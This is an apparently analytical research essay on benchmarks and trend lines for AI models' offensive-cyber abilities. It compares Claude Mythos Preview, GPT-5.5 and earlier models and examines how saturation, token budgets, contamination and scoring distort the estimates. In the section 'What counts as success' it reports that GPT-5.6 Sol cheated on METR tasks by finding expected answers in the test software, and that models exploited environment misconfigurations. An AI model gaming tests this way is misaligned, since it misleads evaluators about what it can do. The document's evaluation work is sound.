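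In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months at 80%, counting from the emergence of reasoning models in late 2024. It made the February estimate internally and described it in its May post.

The token cap probably makes measured growth look slower than it is. AISI found that larger token budgets raise horizon estimates, and that newer models gain the most. A fixed cap therefore lowers the estimates for newer models more than for older ones.

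AISI's results are roughly in line with Lyptus's when compared at the same success rate. If METR's ratio of four to six between 50% and 80% horizons also holds for cyber tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 64 to 96 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out a little over four months later. Doubling every 4.7 months over that period gives a 50% horizon of two to three hours, and Lyptus measured 3.2 hours. The token budgets were also similar. The conversion is rough and its ratio comes from software tasks, but it suggests that neither suite was far easier than the other.

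Peters's horizons don't fit this trend as well. If horizons doubled every 5.7 months, as Lyptus estimated, Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours implies about 70 minutes for June 2025, or somewhat less, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend line. Peters measured six minutes. Fast human solvers and tight limits on tool calls could both have contributed to the gap.

AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. That date shows how recent the strongest abilities are, but it doesn't measure how fast models improved.

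### How the start date changes the trend

AISI compared its trend with METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. From METR's data, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024. Including Mythos Preview changed this only slightly, to 4 months. The last column of the table below converts each doubling time D into growth over a year, 2^(12/D):

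| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 50% | November 2019 to June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, all frontier models | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent models | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Start date not given | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
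| METR's software tasks, as AISI reads them | 80% | Since September 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Lyptus's two estimates show most clearly that the start date matters. Both use the same tasks and method, but leaving out the models from before 2024 cuts the doubling time by a factor of 1.7. AISI's estimate fell by the same factor between November and February, but its post gives a start date only for the February estimate. If the November trend line began much earlier, the shorter period could account for a large part of the drop, even if progress did not speed up that winter.

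If growth speeds up partway through a period, a single trend line gives the wrong rate for both parts. According to The Decoder, Lyptus's horizons rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to roughly three hours in 2026, or about 8.5 doublings in 75 months. At a rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, about 4.4 of those doublings happened after the start of 2024. The other 4.1 took 50 months, or roughly a year each. On these figures, the 9.8-month doubling time is an average of a slow period and a fast one, which makes it a poor forecast for 2026.

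Peters's result is harder to reconcile with a speed-up. His series also starts with GPT-2, yet one straight line with a doubling time of five months fits it well. If he was right about the early years, hacking ability had been growing at close to the recent rate all along and did not speed up in late 2024.

Peters's good fit, with an R² of 0.94, doesn't rule out a bend in the trend. An invented series that doubles every 12 months until the start of 2024 and every 5.7 months after that, with no scatter, also fits a straight line closely. Sampled at the release dates of his seven models, it gives an R² of 0.99 and a doubling time of 9.6 months. This happens because the horizons rise so much overall that the bend is small by comparison.

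Peters and Lyptus disagree mainly about the oldest models. Peters's trend line, which doubles every five months and reaches six minutes in June 2025, would put GPT-2 at about a thirtieth of a second when it came out in November 2019. The shortest task in his study takes half a second, so this part of the line lies outside the range of his tasks. Lyptus puts GPT-2 at 30 seconds, which is about 900 times longer, or nearly ten doublings.

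Neither number is based on much actual hacking. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could only continue a piece of text, so Peters gave them worked examples for the command tasks and scored them zero on all the puzzles without testing them on any. Lyptus's figure for GPT-2 likewise refers to short commands that take a person half a minute. Both studies have only three models from before 2024. The slow early rate is thus the weakest part of the case for a speed-up, because small changes in how to score a model that can barely attempt the tasks can greatly shift the start of the trend line.

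### How well the data support the late-2024 speed-up

AISI tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the fast rate. But this test takes the late-2024 start date as given, so it doesn't show whether growth was slower before then. Testing whether growth sped up would require fitting one line and then two lines to the whole series, and checking whether the second line improves the fit by more than its extra parameters would by chance.

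Leaving out a model also doesn't change the tasks. If the suite contains few tasks of the kind a 2026 model would fail, the trend line will be too steep whichever model is left out.

How many models would such a comparison need? The uncertainty in a slope, called its standard error, is

standard error = s / √Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²

where s is the typical distance of a model from the line in doublings, mᵢ is each model's release date in months and m̄ is the average date. More models, or models spread over a longer time, make the slope more certain. The table uses invented values, with models released at equal intervals over 15 months and a best estimate of 4.7 months. It gives the doubling times within two standard errors of the estimate:

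| Models in the fit | Models typically within a factor of 1.25 of the line | Models typically within a factor of 1.5 of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 to 6.2 months | 3.3 to 8.4 months |
| 12 | 4.0 to 5.8 months | 3.5 to 7.1 months |

With six models and the larger scatter, a doubling time of 8 months would still be possible, and the apparent speed-up could be luck. In the other three cases, an 8-month doubling time would be unlikely. The older rate is also uncertain, so any comparison is weaker than it looks in the table.

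AISI's leave-one-out range suggests that its data resemble the more favourable cases, with either more than six models or less scatter around the line. With six models and the larger scatter, dropping the first or last model would typically move the estimate to about 4.0 or 5.8 months, but AISI's estimate never rose above 5.0 months when it left out a model. AISI lists the small number of models as a concern and says its historical estimates are based on even fewer.

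METR's results support AISI's trend in a way that testing more models on AISI's suite couldn't, because they come from different tasks with different human timings and still show nearly the same recent rate. METR's original trend, which started in 2019, had a doubling time of about seven months, so growth in its software time horizons appears to have sped up too. An odd selection of cyber tasks can't explain that. But the two series include many of the same models, so if developers happened to release several unusually good ones in 2025, both trend lines would be too steep.

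Both suites show a fast rate since late 2024, so that finding is fairly well supported. The size of the change is much less certain, because it depends on the figures for early models. The rate roughly doubled if Lyptus's early figures are right, but stayed almost the same if Peters's are.

Reasoning models may also have brought a one-off jump that looks like a faster trend when a straight line is fitted to the data. Lyptus's recent period could include such a jump because it begins with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which came before the reasoning models. Suppose nine models come out at equal intervals over two years, and the horizon doubles every 12 months throughout, with an extra one-time tripling when the fifth model arrives. A line fitted to all nine gives a doubling time of 5.8 months, almost exactly Lyptus's figure, even though the underlying rate never changed.

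AISI's February estimate largely avoids the problem by starting when reasoning models emerged. A jump at the start raises every model in the series equally, so it doesn't make the line steeper. The doubling time was still 4.7 months, which suggests that the reasoning models improved faster from one to the next. The arrival of a new kind of model is also a reason to start there that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. An analyst who instead tries many dates and keeps the one with the sharpest bend will usually find an apparent break in the trend.

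*Think Fast* (2026) offers some evidence about the cause by estimating time horizons without chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Those horizons double about once a year. Adding tasks that need several rounds of action shortens the doubling time to 319 days, with an uncertainty range of 155 to 612 days. Across different subjects, the estimates run from 246 to 387 days. All of these central estimates are much longer than AISI's 4.7 months for hacking or the 4.2 months it calculated for software.

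If written reasoning accounts for much of the difference, it could plausibly explain the faster growth since late 2024. The comparison is imperfect because *Think Fast* mostly uses questions that a model can answer in one go, while hacking requires it to act, check the result and try again. A direct test would run the same models on the same cyber tasks with and without chain of thought, and compare the two growth rates.

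## How far above the trend were Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", meaning the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic limited access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could look for weaknesses in important software before attackers did.

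The announcement compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, and reported a substantial difference on CyberGym. On a rising trend, every new frontier model beats earlier ones, so that difference alone doesn't show a break from the trend. Opus 4.6 was also easy to beat on some tests. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave each model two hours per task on 898 real vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exploited 54 and Mythos Preview exploited 157. Mythos Preview thus scored about ten times as high as Anthropic's previous best model, but less than three times as high as the best earlier model from any company.

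According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected a competitor to need another six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and the two models looked nearly level.

### AISI's self-contained tasks

AISI's narrow cyber suite offers the most direct comparison with the old trend because AISI had fitted that trend to the same tasks. With the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI concluded that both models "substantially exceeded" the 4.7-month trend as well as the older 8-month one.

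It is much harder to say how far above the trend these two models were, because they rarely failed even on the longest tasks. Their upper error bars are so wide for this reason, and without the token cap AISI couldn't calculate a horizon for them at all.

In the earlier example, the 4.7-month trend predicted a horizon of 40 minutes for 7 April, so a two-hour horizon was about 7 months ahead. If the true horizon were eight hours, or 12 times the prediction, the model would be 4.7 × log2(12), or about 17 months, ahead. Success on every long task makes the higher figure look plausible, but six tasks are too few to establish it.

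Mythos Preview's results were less dramatic on AISI's harder capture-the-flag tasks. In AISI's first report on the model, it succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI called this "continued improvement" and reserved "significant improvement" for the model's performance on simulated networks. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 later outperformed that version of Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

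### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's company-network range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The industrial range, "Cooling Tower", has only seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, but no model had completed it before Mythos Preview.

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on these ranges. The early checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. It was also the first model to finish the range. On "Cooling Tower" it got stuck in the part of the network that consists of ordinary office IT, so its failure there reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI then received the stronger April checkpoint, which completed both ranges:

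| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Axios reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10 in early May, but AISI gave it as 3 of 10 in a later post without explaining the difference.

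With so few attempts, a difference of one completion means little. If a model completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%. Even if the two checkpoints were equally good at "The Last Ones", a difference as large as the one AISI found would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The April checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely, but that is also a small number of successes.

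The range results also don't show how many months ahead of trend the models were. AISI doesn't use the ranges to estimate time horizons, because it has only two of them. It also runs them with up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap used for its trend line, and the budget strongly affects the result. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the computation spent, and the researchers saw no plateau. A weaker model with a large budget can therefore get as far as a stronger one with a small budget, so models need to be compared at the same budget.

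### Two tests of exploit development

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differed most on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave each of nine models three attempts per vulnerability and counted the best outcome. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns (rounds of thinking followed by one action). They did not disable V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to stop a flaw in the engine from giving an attacker access to the rest of the program.

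| Outcome | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Best of the other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 of 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the fault | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Gained some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead grows as the outcomes become more serious. It was moderately ahead at triggering the fault, by 37 to 27, but it was the only model to complete an attack, which it did on almost half the vulnerabilities. Older benchmarks such as CyberGym count a crash as success, so they could easily miss most of this difference.

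GPT-5.5 did manage one complete attack when Lee and Brumley ran it with OpenAI's own command-line tool instead of their standard scaffold, but that is still far short of 18. More turns probably wouldn't have helped much, since the weaker models' failures didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. The gap is harder to interpret because an average attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

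ExploitGym shows a smaller lead, and its size depends on what counts as success. The headline totals, 157 for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, include only attacks that used the vulnerability named in the task. Models often broke in through a different weakness, and including those attacks raises the totals to 226 and 210. GPT-5.5 was ahead on vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), with 22 successes to 12. It also exploited 26 targets that no other model did, while Mythos Preview exploited 56 that no other model did.

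All these ExploitGym results come from tests with the usual protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then turned the protections back on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. As on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's lead was largest on the hardest attacks.

The models weren't tested under quite the same conditions. Wang and colleagues obtained the Mythos Preview results in collaboration with Anthropic, and the model received a file of instructions that the others didn't get. This could account for some of its lead over GPT-5.5. The two-hour limit may have reduced that lead, because Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits when it had six hours, but GPT-5.5 had no six-hour trial for comparison.

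### Epoch AI's combined index

ExploitBench and ExploitGym are too new to show a long-term trend. Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI addresses this by putting results from old and new tests on a single scale.

Epoch AI collected scores from public leaderboards, developers' reports and AISI's charts, sometimes reading the values off a plot. It treated each of AISI's four levels of capture-the-flag tasks as a separate benchmark. It then adjusted the scoring of tests on which a perfect score appeared impossible. For example, about 5% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague to work from, so Epoch AI counted 95% as full marks.

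The next step is to fit the general index's equation, score = σ(α(C − B)), to all the models and tests together. No model has to take every test, as long as other models link the tests.

Suppose α is 1 for three tests, A, B and C. An old model scores 50% on A and 12% on B, so B is two points harder than A. A newer model that never took A scores 73% on B, which puts it one point above B's difficulty and three points above the old model. It scores 27% on C, so C's difficulty is one point above the newer model's ability. If a third model takes only C and scores 50%, it is four points above the old model, even though the two have no test in common.

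The same method can combine tests with different rules on repeated attempts. The fit gives a lower difficulty to a test that counts the best of eight attempts, as long as everyone scores that test the same way. But the chain of comparisons can introduce errors. ExploitBench and ExploitGym tested only recent models, so their positions on the scale depend on a few models that also took older tests.

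Finally, Epoch AI plotted the models' abilities against their release dates and measured how far each was ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from big improvements on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench. These results vary in how independent they are of Anthropic. AISI ran its own ranges, and Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench after Anthropic gave them access to the model. Anthropic helped with the ExploitGym runs, and the SCONE-Bench score of 100% rests on the company's statement that Mythos Preview had exploited every vulnerability tested. A perfect score also can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the test.

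Some results that favour Mythos Preview aren't in the index. AISI didn't publish the average number of steps that the April checkpoint completed on "Cooling Tower", so Epoch AI could not include the checkpoint's three completions. Epoch AI also left out new Anthropic results on how often the model could turn vulnerabilities into full code execution, partly because nobody knew the highest achievable score. Including all these results would probably not have reduced the lead.

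Epoch AI's estimate applies mainly to exploit development. Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities too, but Epoch AI considered the evidence for that less clear, partly because companies had also begun spending much more on searching their software for them.

### Two checkpoints, opposite conclusions

In the weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, several commentators concluded that it had caught up with Mythos Preview. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarised AISI's findings on 30 April by calling the two models comparable. Axios described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) judged the two equal in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. Willison and Schneier both stressed that GPT-5.5 was generally available, unlike Mythos Preview.

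They had good reason to think so. When AISI compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts and the checkpoint in 3 of 10, which is too few attempts to show which model was better at it. GPT-5.5 was ahead on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

AISI's results for the April checkpoint then led to the opposite headline in The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The article reported that this was the version Anthropic had given to its partners, and that no other model had ever completed "Cooling Tower". AISI had tested a different version of Mythos Preview this time, but a reader who followed both stories could have thought it had changed its mind about the model.

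Epoch AI plotted the two Mythos Preview checkpoints separately, and the early one was very close to GPT-5.5. Commentators who saw a tie were therefore right about the version AISI had tested, but not about the version Anthropic's partners were using. Many early comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which made it easier to conclude that they were tied.

The choice of scale also made the gap between the two models look wider. XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, reported its results as odds, the number of successes for each failure. According to The Decoder's description of the chart, the odds were nearly 11 for Mythos Preview and roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5, which are success rates of about 92% and 88%. XBOW thought that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost.

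If the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as capable as GPT-5.5, it was roughly 3 months ahead of trend, and the April checkpoint was about 7 months ahead. Two versions of the same model would then be about four months of progress apart at the old rate. If Anthropic had released the early checkpoint in April, outsiders would have seen a much smaller jump. AISI similarly wrote that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases".

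### How large was the gap?

Both models were ahead of trend on AISI's tasks and on Epoch AI's index, the only two of these measures with an established trend line. The two measures are not fully independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence, because the index includes AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench and ExploitGym, from other researchers, provide further evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits, but they can't show by themselves how much improvement the trend would have predicted.

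Estimates of the size of the gap vary much more. The table converts Epoch AI's estimates into multiples of the predicted time horizon, assuming that horizons double every 4.7 months and that a lead on the index translates directly into a lead in time horizon:

| Model | Months ahead of trend (90% interval) | Multiple of the predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 7 (3 to 13) | 2.8 (1.6 to 6.8) |
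| GPT-5.5 | 3 (1 to 5) | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.1) |

At the old rate, the frontier would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Those ten months are a long time for anyone deciding how quickly to strengthen their defences. The lead could be even larger on AISI's suite, because the results there set no useful upper limit.

If a typical model lands within a factor of 1.5 of the trend line, the cut-off for an unusual result is again 2.25 times the prediction. Mythos Preview's central estimate is above that cut-off, though the bottom of its interval is below it. Even the top of GPT-5.5's interval is below the cut-off, so it could be a good but unremarkable model for its date.

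GPT-5.5 looks stronger on AISI's suite than on Epoch AI's numbers. On the suite, it almost matched Mythos Preview and far exceeded the old trend. The disagreement matters because GPT-5.5 comes from a rival company, so its results could show that Mythos Preview wasn't just a lucky exception. Epoch AI's numbers are only modest evidence of that, while AISI's are considerably stronger evidence if the suite can still measure models this strong.

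## How much of the jump comes from the tests themselves?

By April 2026 AISI's narrow suite was close to the limit of what it could measure. Mythos Preview never failed any of the longest tasks, so the suite could show that the model was above the old trend but not how far above. Other features of the tests can exaggerate a jump, hide it, or only make its size less certain.

### Saturation

A time horizon comes from fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures, and the failures show where the curve falls. If a model never fails, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so there is no best estimate.

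Suppose the six longest tasks in a suite each take an expert ten hours. A model gets five attempts at each, the number AISI usually uses, and succeeds in all 30 runs. The table shows four success rates the model might really have on such tasks and the 80% horizon each implies. The horizon also depends on β, the steepness of the curve. A β of 1 makes the 50% horizon four times the 80% horizon, and a β of 0.77 makes it about six times, which covers the range in METR's original study.

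| True success rate on ten-hour tasks | Chance of 30 successes in 30 runs | 80% horizon if β = 1 | 80% horizon if β = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 90% | 4% | 23 hours | 29 hours |
| 95% | 21% | 48 hours | 76 hours |
| 99% | 74% | 248 hours | 645 hours |

A model with a true success rate of 95% could quite possibly get a perfect score, and one with a rate of 99% probably would, but the time horizons for those two rates differ by a factor of five to eight. The suite has no tasks longer than ten hours, so any estimate beyond that length comes from the assumed curve.

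Saturation makes the size of a jump hard to measure but is unlikely to create one, because the lower end of the estimate is more certain than the upper end. Models tend to pass or fail the same task consistently, so five attempts at one task provide less evidence than attempts at five different tasks. If we cautiously count each of the six tasks as a single trial, a model with a success rate of only 61% would still solve all six about 5% of the time. Its 80% horizon would be roughly three to four hours, over four times the 40 minutes that the 4.7-month trend predicted for 7 April.

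Even before a suite saturates, a few tasks can determine the result. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes, because failing every task of two to four hours lowered the whole curve. At the time, METR's data contained only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025.

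Easy tasks can distort the curve too. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so including them flattens the fit, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. AISI reports 80% horizons, so if its suite behaves like METR's, the shape of the curve more likely hid part of April's jump than exaggerated it.

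Evaluators can restore the upper limit by adding longer tasks, but building them is slow. The Jakarta Post reported that AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the frontier horizon more than doubles while evaluators build such a test.

### Errors in task length

AISI has timed human experts on only a few of its six longest tasks, and both timings and estimates of task length can have large errors. In METR's March analysis, about 80% of individual human timings were within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four.

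Errors like these can exaggerate a jump even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones with overestimated lengths, and only the strongest models' horizon estimates depend on them. METR's very tentative correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% but raises 80% horizons by about 20%.

For AISI, a bad case would be that all six long tasks really take a quarter of their listed time, or two to three hours. Mythos Preview's perfect record would then still suggest a horizon of at least two hours, three times the prediction. The lower bound drops to 45 to 60 minutes, close to the old trend, only if each task is also counted as a single trial. The overestimate would also have to be limited to the long tasks, because if every task in the suite took a quarter of its listed time, all the models' horizons would shrink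 together and the gap would stay the same.

The choice of tasks can also change the apparent rate of progress. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. A change of tasks doesn't explain AISI's April gap, because AISI tested the new models on the suite it had used for the trend. But that suite had only six long tasks, so a different selection could have made the gap larger or smaller.

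### Token budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments in which AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual, up to 50 million per attempt at AISI. Each doubling of the budget raised success rates in AISI's tests by about the same number of percentage points. Models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens on the narrow suite has therefore probably hidden some of the recent progress.

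A token cap can exaggerate a jump if the new model is mainly more efficient. A model that uses fewer tokens per task finishes more tasks before it reaches the cap, even if older models could do the same tasks with more tokens. This could account for part of the April gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides some evidence against a large effect. It matched open-weight models with closed models of similar ability, and the matches stayed the same when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. But Mythos Preview wasn't one of the matched models.

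Comparing models at different token budgets is much more misleading. Lyptus tested GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens and found a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. The Decoder reported that the horizon was 10.5 hours with ten million tokens. That increase equals ten months of progress on Lyptus's trend since 2024, which is more than Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index.

The larger budget probably wasn't responsible for the whole increase. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. If those reruns started from scratch, the model could pass tasks it had failed through bad luck, while any it had passed through good luck still counted as passes. If attempts are independent and β is 1, a second attempt at the failed tasks would raise the horizon from 3.1 to 7.5 hours even with no increase in the token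 budget. METR found that GPT-5 always solved roughly a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had about even odds on the rest. If the same is true of this model, a second attempt would raise the horizon to only about 4.3 hours. Under these two sets of assumptions, the fivefold increase in budget itself accounted for about three to seven months of progress.

AISI's trend avoids this problem by using the same cap for every model. Epoch AI also reduced the problem for AISI's ranges by including only runs with 100 million tokens. The one exception was GPT-4o, which had a lower limit but stopped improving well before reaching it.

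### A trend at constant cost

The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts depending on the model. AISI's open-weight comparison puts a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget would care what each model can do for the same money.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows one way to measure this. It uses completed runs to work out which ones would have succeeded within a given dollar limit, so evaluators don't have to repeat the tests for every limit. On Cybench, success rose unevenly with spending. A constant-cost trend would apply the same limit, say $10 per task, to each frontier model at its release price and plot the resulting horizons.

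Irregular proposes a related measure, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. This figure is high for very small budgets because almost every attempt fails, and it rises again for very large ones because the model keeps spending on attempts that have already gone wrong.

An expensive new model would look less exceptional on a chart that compared models at equal cost. On ExploitBench, an average attempt by Mythos Preview cost four times as much as one by GPT-5.5. Scaling down the estimate from the Lyptus rerun suggests that a fourfold budget is worth very roughly two to five months on AISI's 4.7-month trend. If Mythos Preview was also four times as expensive as the models that set the trend, a large part of its seven-month lead on Epoch AI's index could disappear at equal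 cost. But more spending wouldn't have closed every gap, because the weaker models on ExploitBench mostly failed for reasons other than running out of turns.

Costs can also fall quickly after a new ability appears. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost per solution at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were much cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. A chart that holds cost constant would show an expensive breakthrough later than a chart of the best models does, and would spread it over several releases.

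### What counts as success

A model can pass a test without doing the intended work, for instance by finding the expected answer in the test software. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the horizon depended on how it counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
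|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At the 4.2-month doubling time AISI calculated for software, the lowest and highest estimates are more than 19 months of progress apart. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the runs doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The longest horizon would have suggested a huge jump, but METR concluded, partly from other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

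Counting cheating as success exaggerates a jump if newer models cheat more often, but counting it as failure can hide a jump, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

In hacking tests, it is harder to decide which solutions should count, since finding an unexpected way in is part of the skill. GPT-5.5 trails Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, but nearly matches it when attacks that use a weakness other than the named one also count. Epoch AI notes that CyberGym's instructions don't make it very clear that a model must use the named weakness, so a low score may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the task.

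A fault in the test environment can also make an attack easier than the test's designers intended. Help Net Security reported that a network misconfiguration in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed the error, but similar faults can go unnoticed. Such faults could explain April's results on the narrow suite only if they affected several of the six long tasks and helped the new models much more than the earlier ones. AISI's May post gives no figures on cheating, so it can't show whether such faults explain the results.

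### Published tasks

Training on published tasks exaggerates a jump if a new model was trained on more of them than its predecessors were. METR checked for this by recalculating horizons with only its private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7.

That looks suspicious, but almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from four tasks about optimising AI systems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and the model also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon. Still, a developer can train on the same topics without training on the exact tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics in METR's suite are public. The model's horizon would then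 overstate how much it had improved at everything else.

AISI keeps its tasks private, so they are much less likely to appear in models' training data. Contamination is a more plausible problem for Epoch AI's index, which includes public tests such as Cybench and several benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities. Training data may include descriptions of those vulnerabilities, or even working attacks. But models from the same period could have been trained on similar material, so contamination can't easily explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

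### Changes in the test setup

If evaluators improve their scaffold just as a new model comes out, the measured jump includes both improvements. If they keep an old scaffold for too long, they may miss what the new model can do. AISI's simple scaffold is therefore more likely to hide a jump than to exaggerate one. AISI and Irregular say they can't determine exactly how much of the gain from larger budgets comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

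Combining results from different setups can create a false acceleration. In June 2025, Peters measured a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. About eight months later, the best models in Lyptus's study had horizons of a little over three hours. A line through those two results would imply a doubling time of about 1.6 months. But the two studies had different setups, and Peters (2025) lists its use of a single attempt per task as a limitation.

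OpenAI changed its capture-the-flag setup between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI treated the results before and after the change as separate benchmarks to avoid this kind of error. Epoch AI had less control over ExploitGym, where only Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions.

### Scores that can't reach 100%

Some tasks are impossible as written, which lowers the maximum achievable score. This shrinks the score gaps between strong models and can hide a jump. Epoch AI corrects for this by setting the maximum score at 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym.

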